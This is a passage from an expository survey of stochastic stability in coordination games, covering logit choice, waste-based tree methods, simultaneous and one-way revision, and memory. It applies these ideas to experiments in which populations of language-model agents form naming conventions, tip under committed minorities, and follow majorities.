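Yet only one of the five sessions reached the equal convention, while three reached the one with the highest product of payoffs. This does not refute the prediction, because 200 periods are too few to observe long-run selection. In three earlier pilot sessions, subjects could see the other group's payoffs, and all three sessions settled on the equal convention within a few periods. The subjects may have brought a norm of fairness with them, which would have fixed the convention long before rare deviations could select one.

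In the experiments, people made some mistakes more often than others, but the results do not settle whether the payoff lost or the payoff earned matters more. This could change the prediction for the file-format game. If agents erred 2.25% of the time when format 1 was the better choice and 20.85% of the time when format 2 was, a population of 100 would spend nearly all its time near convention 1 in the long run. Lim and Neary measured these rates in a different game, so they are not a forecast for the file-format game. When the noise does not vanish, even a constant ratio between the two error rates can change which convention wins.

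To predict which convention noise selects, a developer would therefore have to measure how often agents deviate, and towards which actions, in each convention and in the mixed states between them. Researchers have since begun to measure these rates in language models.

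## Selection without a potential or reversibility, 2010 to 2021

The Gibbs formula for logit choice holds only if the game has a potential and the agents revise one at a time. Groups of programs can easily violate both conditions. For example, they may all answer in the same round, or program A may read program B's output while B never reads A's. The formula then fails, but theorists can often still work out which convention prevails as the noise vanishes.

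### The payoff given up in a move

In 2010 Alós-Ferrer and Netzer extended the tree method to logit agents in any finite game, with almost any rule for who revises when. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2016), in *On the convergence of logit-response to (strict) Nash equilibria*, restate the method. In each period some set J of agents revises. If they take the population from state s to state s′, the waste of the move is

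W = Σ_{j in J} [ highest payoff j could get − payoff j gets from its action in s′ ],

where both payoffs are measured against what the others are doing in s. An agent that chooses a best reply adds nothing to the sum. An agent that revises and keeps a poor action does add to it, because it had the chance to do better.

Waste replaces the number of mistakes in Young's method. Agents who revise at the same time choose independently, so their probabilities multiply and their losses add up. The rest of the method stays the same, and the states whose trees have the lowest total waste are stochastically stable.

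An example with two agents who have different stakes shows how the result can differ from the one the potential would give. The table shows what each agent loses by being the only one to leave a convention.

| | Leaving convention 1 | Leaving convention 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 2 | 1 |
| Agent B | 2 | 10 |

If the agents revise one at a time, leaving convention 1 wastes 2 whichever agent errs first, because the other can then follow without loss. Leaving convention 2 wastes only 1, because A can err first and B will then prefer format 1. Convention 1 is harder to leave, so it prevails.

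This game has no exact potential, since the payoff changes around the four-step cycle are −2, +10, −1 and +2, which add up to 9 rather than 0. It does have a weighted potential, a function whose change, multiplied by a fixed weight for the deviating agent, equals that agent's payoff change. With a weight of 1 for A and 4 for B, the function is 0 in convention 1 and 0.5 in convention 2. Logit agents therefore settle on convention 1, which has the lower weighted potential. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer call the selection of potential maximizers a "knife-edge result" because it fails once exact potentials are relaxed to weighted ones. If the function only has to rise whenever a deviating agent gains, the stochastically stable states may not even be Nash equilibria.

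Convention 2 prevails instead, with the same payoffs, when A and B are replaced by two large groups of N agents each, where every agent meets everyone in the other group and responds to its average payoff. Members of group B give up format 2 only after five sixths of group A have switched to format 1. Each of these mistakes loses 1, so leaving convention 2 requires a total loss of about 0.83N. Leaving convention 1 requires a loss of only about 0.33N, because only one sixth of group A has to err, at a loss of 2 each. The result changes because a single mistake in group A is no longer enough to make anyone in B switch, as it was when A was one agent.

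Staudigl (2011), in *Stochastic stability in asymmetric binary choice coordination games*, solved this problem for any two large groups with two actions each. With many agents, the path out of a convention is nearly a continuous curve, and optimal control theory gives the curve with the least resistance. The solution covers equally likely mistakes, the logit rule and the probit rule. Under the probit rule, the random terms in agents' payoffs are normally distributed, and the resistance of a mistake is half the square of the payoff the agent loses by making it. Staudigl thought that the work since 1993 had ruled out a robust theory of selection by these methods, and that theorists should instead compute the selected convention for whole families of noise rules.

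### Revising at the same time

When two agents earn 1 if their names match and nothing otherwise, and both revise in every round, each tends to copy the name the other has just used. If they match, they will probably match again in the next round, but if they mismatch, they will probably swap names and still mismatch.

A's next choice depends only on B's present choice, and B's next choice only on A's. The choices therefore form two separate sequences, one going from A to B to A and the other from B to A to B. In each sequence, the name changes with the same small probability in either direction, so in the long run each name appears half of the time, whatever name appears in the other sequence. The agents thus spend a quarter of their time in each of the four states and mismatch half of the time.

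This is true at any noise level. At β = 5 each agent copies the other with probability 99.3%, and if they revised one at a time, they would mismatch only 0.7% of the time. When they revise together, less noise only lengthens the spells of matching and mismatching. At β = 5 the agents match for about 75 rounds on average and then mismatch for about 75.

Auletta and colleagues worked out when simultaneous revision leaves the process reversible. It does so exactly when the potential is a sum of terms that each involve only two agents. If three agents earn something only when all three use format 1, for example, the process is reversible when they revise one at a time but not when they all revise at once. When it is reversible under simultaneous revision, the share of time in state x is proportional to

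Σ_y exp(β [ Σᵢ Φ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − (n − 2) Φ(x) ]),

where n is the number of agents, y runs over all states, and Φ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) is the potential if agent i alone changed to its action in y. For the two agents choosing names, the sum comes to (exp(β) + 1)² in every state, so each state gets a quarter.

In the file-format game, simultaneous revision does not split the time equally, because the stakes differ. These are the long-run shares for two agents at β = 1:

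| | One revises at a time | Both revise every round |
|---|---|---|
| Both play 1 | 25.1% | 8.1% |
| Both play 2 | 68.1% | 51.2% |
| Mismatch | 6.8% | 40.7% |

Mismatches are six times as common in the right-hand column, yet in both columns 28.5% of choices are for format 1. Auletta and colleagues proved that the expected number of agents playing each action is the same whether agents revise one at a time or simultaneously, provided the network is bipartite, meaning that the agents fall into two groups and every link runs between them. An observer could not distinguish these two populations by counting how many agents use each format. On a network that is not bipartite, the expected counts can differ by an amount that depends on β and on how far the network is from bipartite. For three agents on a triangle at β = 1, format 1 gets 5.1% of choices when agents revise one at a time and 0.8% when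 they revise simultaneously.

As β grows, mismatches in the file-format game disappear under either timing and convention 2 prevails. More generally, Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2012) proved in *Robust stochastic stability* that in symmetric two-action games where each action becomes more attractive as more agents use it, logit agents select the potential maximizers whatever the timing of revisions. However, simultaneous revision does not avoid the long waits. The bound that Auletta and colleagues prove on the mixing time for coordination games on networks still grows exponentially with β.

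The two agents choosing names would do much better if they sometimes revised alone. If only one of them revises in one round out of ten, they mismatch about 10% of the time at β = 5 instead of 50%, and the share goes to zero as β grows. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer proved in their 2016 article that something similar holds in every weakly acyclic game, that is, whenever best replies by one player at a time can lead from any state to a strict equilibrium. If each agent has some chance of revising alone, only strict equilibria can be stochastically stable. The proof rebuilds a tree:

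1. Take a state that is not a strict equilibrium, and the tree with the least waste that leads to it.
2. From this state, follow best replies by one agent at a time until they reach a strict equilibrium. These moves waste nothing.
3. Add these moves to the tree and remove the arrows they replace, including the arrow out of the strict equilibrium. The result is a tree that leads to the strict equilibrium.
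4. The arrow out of the strict equilibrium must have wasted something, so the new tree has less waste than the old one. The original state therefore cannot be stochastically stable.

The theorem guarantees that the population settles on strict equilibria but does not determine which ones. In games that are not weakly acyclic, the population may not settle on a strict equilibrium at all. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer give an example in which play can drift among four tied states without waste. If leaving this group of states wastes more than leaving the game's only strict equilibrium, the population spends its time in the tied states.

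Ties also cause trouble in an example by Coucheney and colleagues, which we can picture as two agents who share the job of checking a file. Each earns 1 if at least one of them checks it. When both check, neither would lose anything by stopping, so both may stop in the same round without waste, and the file goes unchecked. Leaving it unchecked is not an equilibrium, since either agent would gain by checking, but it is stochastically stable if the agents can revise together. If they always do, the file goes unchecked in one round out of nine even as the noise vanishes. The game has an exact potential, and the example showed that one of Alós-Ferrer and Netzer's 2010 theorems was missing a condition. The theorem had stated that play converges to Nash equilibria in a class of games that includes this one.

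Making joint revisions rare reduces the problem. When there is almost no noise, agents that each revise independently in only 1% of rounds leave the file unchecked in about one round in 2,400. The unchecked state disappears altogether only if the chance of revising goes to zero along with the noise.

Marden and Shamma (2012), in *Revisiting log-linear learning*, looked for small changes to the logit rule that would let it still select potential maximizers under looser conditions. They wanted to use the rule to control groups of machines, which cannot realistically revise their actions strictly one at a time. Their variants allow synchronous revision, agents with limited information, and sets of available actions that change over time.

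The derivation of the Gibbs formula assumes that an agent has the same options before and after it moves, so it can fail when the set of available actions changes. For example, an agent might be able to change its format only one step at a time, between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 3. Formats 1 and 2 have the same payoff, and format 3 has a payoff 9 higher. An agent using format 1 cannot choose format 3, so moving to format 2 wastes nothing. An agent using format 2 can choose format 3, so moving back to format 1 wastes 9. The difference in waste between the two moves no longer matches the difference in potential between formats 1 and 2, which is zero.

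In the binary version of the rule, an agent draws one available alternative at random and compares only it with the current action. An agent now makes the same comparison when moving from 1 to 2 as when moving back, so neither move involves waste. *From Game-theoretic Multi-agent Log Linear Learning to Reinforcement Learning* (2018) restates Marden and Shamma's theorem that under this rule the stochastically stable states of a potential game are exactly the potential maximizers. The theorem requires that agents can reverse every change of action and can reach every action, possibly over several steps.

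### One-way influence

A game can also lose its potential because influence runs in only one direction. Suppose that A reads B, B reads C and C reads A. Each agent earns 1 if its name matches that of the agent it reads, and they revise one at a time. Kolmogorov's test needs only a loop of four moves, during which C keeps playing name 1:

1. B switches to name 2, although C plays 1. B's payoff changes by −1.
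2. A switches to name 2 to match B. A's payoff changes by +1.
3. B returns to name 1 to match C. B's payoff changes by +1.
4. A returns to name 1 to match B. A's payoff changes by +1.

The sum is 2, so the population goes round this loop e^(2β) times as often as in reverse, or about 7.4 times as often at β = 1. The process is therefore not reversible. In reverse, A would have to change before B does, and A has no reason to do that.

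This cannot be seen in the long-run shares. When all three agents agree, the chosen agent breaks the agreement with probability 1/(1 + exp(β)). When one agent differs from the other two, agreement returns only if that agent is chosen and copies the one it reads, which has probability 1/3 × exp(β)/(1 + exp(β)). Disagreement is therefore 3 exp(−β) times as common as agreement. The ratio is exactly the same when every agent reads both of the others and gives each half the weight, where influence is mutual and the Gibbs formula holds.

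The two populations differ in how disagreement moves. If A is the odd one out, B becomes the odd one out next exp(β) times as often as C does in the one-way population, while both are equally likely in the two-way population. An observer would need a record in time order to tell the populations apart. Researchers have since looked for such one-way circulation in language models.

One-way influence does not by itself change which convention prevails. If the three agents play the file-format game instead, a single mistake can spread around the whole ring without further waste. Leaving convention 1 then wastes 2 and leaving convention 2 wastes 3, so convention 2 prevails. The same is true of longer rings.

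The outcome can change if some agents read nobody. Suppose A reads B, but B ignores A and earns 0.1 more from format 1 than from format 2. As the noise vanishes, B uses format 1 almost all the time and A copies it, so convention 1 prevails, as it would if a thousand agents read B. When influence is one-way, a developer therefore needs to know which agents the others read and what those agents prefer.

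### Memory of past plays

Memory breaks reversibility even when all agents influence one another equally. Suppose each new choice depends on the last two choices made in the group, so the state is a list of those two choices, older first. If the list is 1, 1 and someone chooses 2, it becomes 1, 2. The next list must then start with 2, so the population can return to 1, 1 only by way of 2, 1. The move from 1, 1 to 1, 2 has positive probability but the reverse move has probability zero, so detailed balance fails at every noise level.

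Young's adaptive play was already non-reversible in 1993, but the tree method works without reversibility. Including memory makes the set of states larger, and there is no longer a simple formula for the time spent in each.

An observer who records only the sequence of plays may not see the irreversibility. With two actions and a memory of two plays, the pattern 1, 1, 2 is exactly as common as 2, 1, 1, because the first ends a run of 1s, the second starts one, and runs start as often as they end. Each choice depends only on the previous two plays, so this is enough to give the whole sequence the same statistics backwards and forwards. In this case, the irreversibility shows only in the lists of remembered plays to which the agents respond.

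The tree method needs a finite number of states, which a list of bounded length provides. If payoffs can depend on the entire history of play, *Robust Stochastic Stability in Dynamic and Reactive Environments* (2021) notes that it is unclear how to apply trees in general. A follow-up, *A Coupling Approach to Analyzing Games with Dynamic Environments* (2022), proves that logit agents still select the potential maximizer when the game's incentives stay aligned with a fixed potential game that has only one maximizer.

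### More actions and mixed rules

With three or more actions, a population could leave a convention through many combinations of different mistakes. Under the logit rule, the shortest combination need not be the most likely one. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2017), in *Positive feedback in coordination games*, found a condition that makes the search much shorter. The advantage of any action i over any other action j must be greater against a partner who plays i than against a partner who plays some third action k:

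payoff(i against i) − payoff(j against i) > payoff(i against k) − payoff(j against k).

Their theorem also assumes that every subset of the actions has a mixed equilibrium. In a large population, the most likely escape from a convention is then the same mistake, repeated until the convention breaks down.

Hwang and Rey-Bellet illustrate this with a choice among three computer operating systems. Two users of the same system each get 4 on system 1, 5 on system 2 and 6 on system 3. When two users have different systems, one gets 1 and the other gets −1. The user of system 2 gains against a user of system 1, 3 gains against 2, and 1 gains against 3. If everyone uses system 1, repeated mistakes towards system 2 waste 0.5N before the population leaves the convention, and repeated mistakes towards system 3 waste 1.25N. By the theorem, no mixture of the two kinds of mistake wastes less than 0.5N.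 The least wasteful way out of convention 2 leads to system 3 and wastes 0.73N, and the least wasteful way out of convention 3 leads to system 1 and wastes 1.25N. The tree with the least waste therefore runs from 1 to 2 to 3, so the convention that prevails is everyone using system 3.

The earlier game with a third file format does not meet the condition. Format 3's advantage over format 1 is 1 against a partner who uses format 3, but 2 against a partner who uses format 2. Analyzing that game under the logit rule would therefore require considering mixtures of mistakes too.

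Hwang and Rey-Bellet also applied their result to bargaining in which each side demands a share and both get nothing if the demands are incompatible. Logit agents settle on the division with the highest product of payoffs. If agents deviate only on purpose, they settle on a more equal division.

All of these results assume that everyone follows the same kind of rule. Newton (2021), in *Conventions under Heterogeneous Behavioural Rules*, the published version of *Building Stable Conventions*, asked when agents who follow different rules can share a population without changing which convention is stable. Newton's answer uses a condition that Marcin Peski introduced in 2010. The condition concerns every state in which an agent might switch from format 2 to format 1, and the mirror image of that state, in which everyone has the opposite format. It favours format 2 if the switch to format 1 is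 never more likely than the opposite switch in the mirror image, and if this remains true when more agents in the mirror image use format 2. Peski proved that convention 2 is then stochastically stable.

Logit agents in the file-format game pass this test. Suppose an agent adds up its payoffs from five partners, two using format 1 and three using format 2. Switching from format 2 to format 1 wastes 3 × 3 − 2 × 2 = 5. In the mirror image, with two partners using format 2 and three using format 1, switching from format 1 to format 2 wastes 3 × 2 − 2 × 3 = 0. Agents also pass the test if all their mistakes are equally likely.

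Newton proved that rules that pass can be combined. One agent may alternate between them, different agents may follow different ones, and agents may revise together or separately. Convention 2 therefore remains stochastically stable on any network when some agents follow the logit rule and others make all mistakes with equal probability. The network may include one-way links, as long as each agent's own payoffs meet the condition. Convention 1 may also be stable, as it was for four agents who each had three partners and made all mistakes with equal probability.

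Newton's theorem does not cover mixtures of rules that favour different conventions. One such mixture combines self-interested agents with agents that count their partner's payoff as much as their own. An agent of the second kind counts a loss of 6 if it leaves convention 1 (2 for itself and 4 for its partner) and a loss of 4 if it leaves convention 2 (3 for itself and 1 for its partner). A population made up entirely of these agents selects convention 1, and it would do so whenever agents gave their partner's payoff more than a third of the weight of their own. But if one of them is paired with a self-interested agent and they revise one at a time, the pair selects convention 2. The self-interested agent has the smaller loss from leaving either convention, and it loses 2 by leaving convention 1 but 3 by leaving convention 2.

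## Naming conventions among language-model agents, 2024 to 2026

In the naming game, agents meet in pairs and try to use the same name for something. Every name gives the same payoff if both agents use it, so payoffs cannot explain which name a group settles on. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical version, in which each agent keeps a list of names. A speaker picks a name from its list. If the listener's list also contains that name, both agents delete all their other names. If not, the listener adds it. Once every list contains only the same name, the lists can't change, because no speaker has another name to offer.

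De Nobili and colleagues let a language model decide whether the listener recognizes the name. The models sometimes rejected names that were on the listener's list and accepted names that were not. Let π be the probability of accepting a name on the list and φ the probability of accepting one that is not. In a large group, one of two competing names takes over when 3π − 2φ − 1 is above zero. This expression is 2 for a perfect listener and −0.5 for one that answers at random. In this version, errors affect how a group reaches a convention but cannot break up an established one, because an agent that wrongly rejects its only name still keeps it.

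### Equal payoffs, unequal choices

In Ashery and colleagues' experiments, agents could choose any name at every meeting, so errors could break up a convention. In the main experiment, 24 copies of one model met in random pairs, and each chose a name from ten letters. Each agent gained 100 points for a match, lost 50 for a mismatch, and saw a record of its last five meetings. The instructions did not mention a population, and the letters appeared in a new random order each time. The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama.

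With two names, each is the better choice when more than half of the other agents use it, and an agent that abandons either convention on its own loses 150 points. Neither convention is therefore risk-dominant. The model with equally likely mistakes and the logit rule both predict that, over an unlimited run, the population will spend as much time in one convention as in the other.

For all four models, groups of agents settled on a shared name. With three of the models, they did so by population round 15, after at most about 30 meetings per agent. Groups of 200 took about as many rounds as groups of 24. Some letters became the shared name much more often than others, and the most common letters differed between models.

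Some of this comes from what agents choose before they have any experience. When the whole alphabet was available, agents of one Llama model usually started with A, and their groups settled on A. But a preference can also arise during the game. When the only options were Q and M, agents of all four models chose each letter about half the time at their first meeting. Yet M won in all 40 runs with Llama 3, all 40 with Llama 3.1 and 36 of 40 with Llama 2. It won in 26 of 40 with Claude, but this is weaker evidence because a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. Ashery and colleagues call the name that wins more often the strong name and the other the weak name.

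### How often agents abandon a name that works

To find out where the preference for M comes from, Ashery and colleagues measured how Llama 3.1 chooses after its first few meetings. The table compares memories that are identical except that Q and M are swapped. If the model treated the names alike, the two columns would be equal.

| The agent's last two meetings | Chooses M | Chooses Q when the names are exchanged |
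|---|---|---|
| Matched on M twice | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| Played Q against M, then matched on M | 100% | 99.6% |
| Matched on Q, then played Q against M | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Played M against Q, then Q against M | 84.8% | 45.1% |

M has the advantage in every row. The gap is largest after two mismatches, which are common early on, before the group has agreed on anything. In the first row, where a name has worked twice, agents abandon M 0.1% of the time and Q 1.1% of the time. Bergin and Lipman warned about this situation, in which unequal error rates select a convention that the payoffs do not favour.

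A simplified example shows how much such a difference could matter. Suppose 24 agents revise one at a time, each responding to all the others' current choices. They err 0.1% of the time when M is the more common name and 1.1% of the time when Q is. Leaving either convention takes 12 mistakes, but the group spends about 3.5 trillion times as long on M as on Q. The real agents respond to their own memories, so this example doesn't predict their behavior.

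The error rates also change with experience. After a single match, Llama 3.1 abandons M 1.0% of the time and Q 0.3% of the time. After a single mismatch, it is more likely to adopt its partner's name if that name is Q than if it is M. A developer who tested the model after one meeting would therefore have wrongly predicted that Q would become the convention.

Llama 3.1 also abandoned Q in a way that the theory of rare mistakes does not describe. When Ashery and colleagues started a group in which every agent remembered only matches on Q, the group switched to M immediately, without any agents committed to M. The third row of the table suggests how this can happen. An agent that has matched on Q and then meets one partner playing M will usually play M next, which can make its next partner switch too. If each deviation leads to more than one further deviation on average, the deviations multiply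 and the convention collapses. For this model, everyone playing Q is a Nash equilibrium of the game but not a stable state of the group. The file-format population at β = 1 likewise drifted out of convention 1 without an unusual run of mistakes.

Groups of the other three models stayed with whichever name they started on for as long as Ashery and colleagues observed them.

### How many committed agents overturn a name

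Ashery and colleagues also measured how firmly groups hold to a name. They started each group in full agreement on Q or M, then added a committed minority of agents that always play the other name.

| Model | Runs won by M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 (42%) | none |
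| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports a threshold of about 25% in a similar experiment with people. Only Claude came close to this for both names. The figures for the models are rough, because one agent in a group of 24 is about 4% of the group and each figure is based on ten runs or fewer.

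A simple rule gives a useful comparison. Suppose that each uncommitted agent plays the name that most of its last five partners played. If x is the share of all plays that use the new name and c is the committed share, a large group comes to rest where

x = c + (1 − c) B(x),

where B(x) is the probability that at least three of five random plays use the new name. When c is below about 16.5%, the equation has a solution with x below 30%, and the group gets stuck there with most agents still using the old name. Above 16.5% that solution disappears and nearly everyone adopts the new name. Agents who follow this rule would give way to four or five committed agents in a group of 24, whichever name they were using. Claude needed five in both directions. The Llama models did not treat the names alike, and Llama 2 held on to both names much longer than this rule would.

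In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) repeated the experiment with twelve smaller models whose weights are public. Ten formed conventions, and nine of those were then tested with committed minorities. A minority of 20% was enough to overturn the convention in two models, 30% in two others and 40% in three. The remaining two kept their conventions even at 40%, the largest minority tested.

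### Whether the models had read the answer

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) objected that the agents might be reproducing published research on coordination games. They showed 14 models the instructions and asked what the instructions resembled. Most identified a coordination game and advised repeating a choice that had succeeded.

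In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered that this advice would not produce a shared convention. If every agent kept the first name that worked, different pairs would remain stuck on different names. The researchers asked models whether they were facing one partner or a population, and the models always answered one partner. They also argued that a memorized script could not explain why committed minorities succeed or why Llama 3.1 abandons Q by itself.

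The theory of stochastic stability derives the consequences of a given response rule, so it applies equally well to a rule that agents learned from economics papers. A shared preference for certain names matters more than the rule's origin, because it can determine the outcome before the agents have learned anything from one another.

Bin Tareaf found evidence that copies of a model share a preference among the names. At first, all agents saw the ten names in the same order. When each agent instead saw them in its own random order, seven of eight models still reached agreement in every run. They took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long as before, but were still at least twice as fast as agents following the classical rules. Bin Tareaf concludes that a shared preference among the names themselves produces much of the agreement, although some negotiation takes place once position on the list no longer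 helps. This resembles Lewis's answer that people choose what stands out. Gilbert objected that this answer gives people no reason to do so, but copies of one model do not need a reason because they tend to make the same choice anyway.

### From two agents to ten thousand

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied groups too large to run with a live model. An agent that remembers up to five meetings about two words can have 1,365 possible memories. For each memory, the researchers extracted the model's probability of choosing each word, then simulated groups using these probabilities. Where they compared the simulations with live agents, the results agreed closely.

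They used eleven pairs of words from a collection designed to detect stereotypes, and four models: GPT-4o, Phi-4, QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1 70B. A group's preference could differ from that of its members in three ways:

- Interaction could amplify a preference. Agents of GPT-4o and Llama that leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" formed groups that settled on "Mexican" more often than the agents' first choices would suggest.
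- It could create a preference. Agents that were neutral between "White" and "African" formed groups that favoured "African".
- It could reverse a preference. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

The results also depended on the model. Given "her" and "his", all four models made similar first choices, but groups of QwQ and Phi settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama on "his".

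Larger groups were more predictable. The share of runs that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and then 100% as the groups of GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" grew. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement settled on the strong word. This size was two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for QwQ with "Black" and "White".

In a small group, a few lucky early matches can give either word a decisive lead. In a large group, such luck averages out, and Flint and colleagues describe what remains with the equation

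dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

Here x_k is the share of agents with memory k, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i will have memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The first term subtracts agents whose next meeting gives them a new memory, and the double sum adds those who end up with memory k. Since all agents start with an empty memory, a large group follows nearly the same path every time. It settles on the word whose basin of attraction contains that starting point.

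A group can stay at consensus only if the shares no longer change. Flint and colleagues calculated whether a small number of agents with other memories would multiply or die out near such a state. For GPT-4o and Phi, the deviating agents die out whichever word the group has agreed on, in all eleven word pairs, so either word could last as a convention. For Llama, they often multiply when the group has agreed on one of the two words. For example, if a group had agreed on "American", a few agents using "Mexican" would multiply among Llama agents but die out among GPT-4o agents.

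Although the payoffs allow either "less" or "more" to become a convention, neither consensus is stable for Llama, and large groups keep using both words. Small groups reach agreement by chance, after a wait that grows very quickly with their size. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) ran simulations with the same stored probabilities and found an average wait of 954 rounds for 100 agents and 188,700 rounds for 200. When each of the 200 agents had only four fixed partners, the wait fell to 87 rounds. Theoretical work had found similarly large differences between mixed populations and some local networks, but in the time needed to leave a convention rather than reach one.

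### The name that wins and the name that lasts

Two methods predict which name a group will settle on from how its agents choose. The first identifies the basin of attraction the group starts in. The second, used in the long-run theory, identifies the convention that is harder to leave. In the file-format game, both predict convention 2 when the population starts evenly split between the formats. An even split is below the 60% threshold for convention 1, so the population moves to convention 2, which also takes more mistakes to leave.

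Ashery and colleagues suggested that in their groups, too, the name that wins from empty memories is harder to overturn, because the strong name's basin is both "larger and deeper". Passaro and colleagues tested this more broadly, using the eleven word pairs, four models and well-mixed groups of 10,000 agents. In 34 of the 44 cases, the word that won from empty memories also took a larger committed minority to overturn. Four cases were ties, and in the other six the winning word was easier to overturn. The table gives the median committed minority for each model.

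| Model | To overturn the strong word | To overturn the weak word |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 44% | 23% |
| Phi-4 | 29% | 26% |

The two predictions must agree when only one consensus is stable, because the group cannot settle on the other. This accounts for much of the gap for Llama. When both are stable, the predictions need not agree. A new group's choice depends on how agents respond to short, mixed memories, while an established group's depends on how they respond to a long run of matches. A model can favour different words in these two situations, just as Llama 3.1 favoured Q after one meeting and M after two.

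The size of the committed minority needed to overturn a word is also an imperfect measure of the word's long-run stability. Committed agents push the rival word at every meeting, whereas the long-run theory concerns ordinary agents who err by chance. A word that withstands a larger committed minority than its rival could still be easier to dislodge if its users err more often.

The thresholds for the two directions can differ greatly. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured thresholds for labels of emotions, again with equal payoffs. For one pair of labels in a population of DeepSeek agents, 3% of committed agents was enough to overturn the first label, but overturning the second took more than 63%. In large populations, each threshold settled at a fixed share, so the number of committed agents needed grows in proportion to the population, as the number of mistakes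 does in the theory's mixed populations.

The network can also change which convention wins. Passaro and colleagues found that when GPT-4o agents in well-mixed groups of 10,000 chose between "she" and "he", "she" won every run. When each agent had four fixed partners, "he" won 95% of runs. Such reversals were rare. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs in every condition. But reversals could not happen under the logit rule, for which Blume showed that the network has no effect on the convention selected.

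### When consensus is absorbing

The long-run theory can select a convention only if agents sometimes leave the one they have reached. In Flint and colleagues' equation, consensus is an exact resting point only if agents who remember five matches on a word choose that word with probability 1. If they do so for both words, both conventions are absorbing, meaning that the group never leaves the one it reaches, and which one it reaches depends on its early history.

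Whether the probability is exactly 1 depends partly on how the software draws a word from the model. The standard formula converts the model's score for each possible word into a probability that is always above zero, so an agent will eventually deviate, even if the chance is one in a billion. Ashery and colleagues, however, limited each draw to the ten most likely continuations. If the other name is not among those ten, its probability is exactly zero and the agent will never deviate. Two groups of the same model could therefore behave differently in the long run because of one setting, although nobody could tell them apart in an experiment of ordinary length.

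Small deviation rates can matter sooner when a convention is fragile. In the simulations by Passaro and colleagues, well-mixed groups of Llama agents that had agreed on "short" abandoned it with no committed agents present. Flint and colleagues had calculated that this consensus was weakly stable, but their calculation assumes that nobody deviates while everyone agrees. A low but steady rate of deviation could be enough to end a weakly stable consensus, which would explain why the simulations differed from the calculation. To test this, a researcher would have to measure how often an agent abandons a word after five matches in a row, rather than after one or two.

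## Language-model groups that follow the logit curve, 2024 to 2026

In the naming experiments, agents remembered a few past meetings, so predicting a group's behaviour meant tracking hundreds of possible memories. Prediction is much simpler if agents remember nothing and see everyone's current choice, because each agent's decision then depends only on how many others support each option. Researchers have measured this dependence in more than a dozen language models, and most closely follow the logit rule.

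### How strongly agents follow a majority

In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, first circulated in 2024, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) started each group with half its agents supporting each of two meaningless options, "k" and "z". At each step, the software picked one agent at random and showed it which option every other agent supported, listing those agents under random names. The agent replied with the option it wanted to support, and it earned nothing for agreeing with the others. To cancel out any preference for a letter, the researchers swapped the two letters at random between steps.

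Let m be the share of agents on the first option minus the share on the second, so m is 0 at an even split and 1 or −1 at full agreement. For nine of the ten models, the probability of choosing the first option was close to

P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. This is the logit rule in another form, because the odds of choosing the first option are exp(2βm). The number β, which the researchers call the majority force, is the inverse noise. At β = 2, an agent facing a 60–40 split joins the majority 69% of the time, and an agent facing an 80–20 split does so 92% of the time. The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which leaned slightly against small majorities.

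As with two equally good names, a large group can hold a majority only if β is above a threshold, which is 1 on this scale. Full agreement requires a higher β. Near consensus, a fraction of about exp(−2β) of the agents disagrees with the majority at any moment. A group of N agents therefore averages less than one dissenter only if β is above about ½ ln N, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

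In groups of 50 agents that each revised about ten times, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. For most models, β fell as the group grew. The largest group that could fully agree had about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β stayed above the threshold even at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. The University of Konstanz's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* compares these limits with Dunbar's number, the 150 to 200 people who can get along in a group without rigid rules.

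### Why the majority force fell in larger groups

Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, repeated the measurement with the same prompt on six models. β still fell with group size for GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B. It did not fall for the other three models, which are all newer than the original study. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed the majority without error at every size, and β for DeepSeek-chat stayed at about 1.9.

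Itkin attributes the decline to misreading long lists. The older models recognized a 75–25 majority at any length but became worse at detecting a narrow one as the list grew. When Itkin added the totals for each option to GPT-4o's prompt, the decline disappeared.

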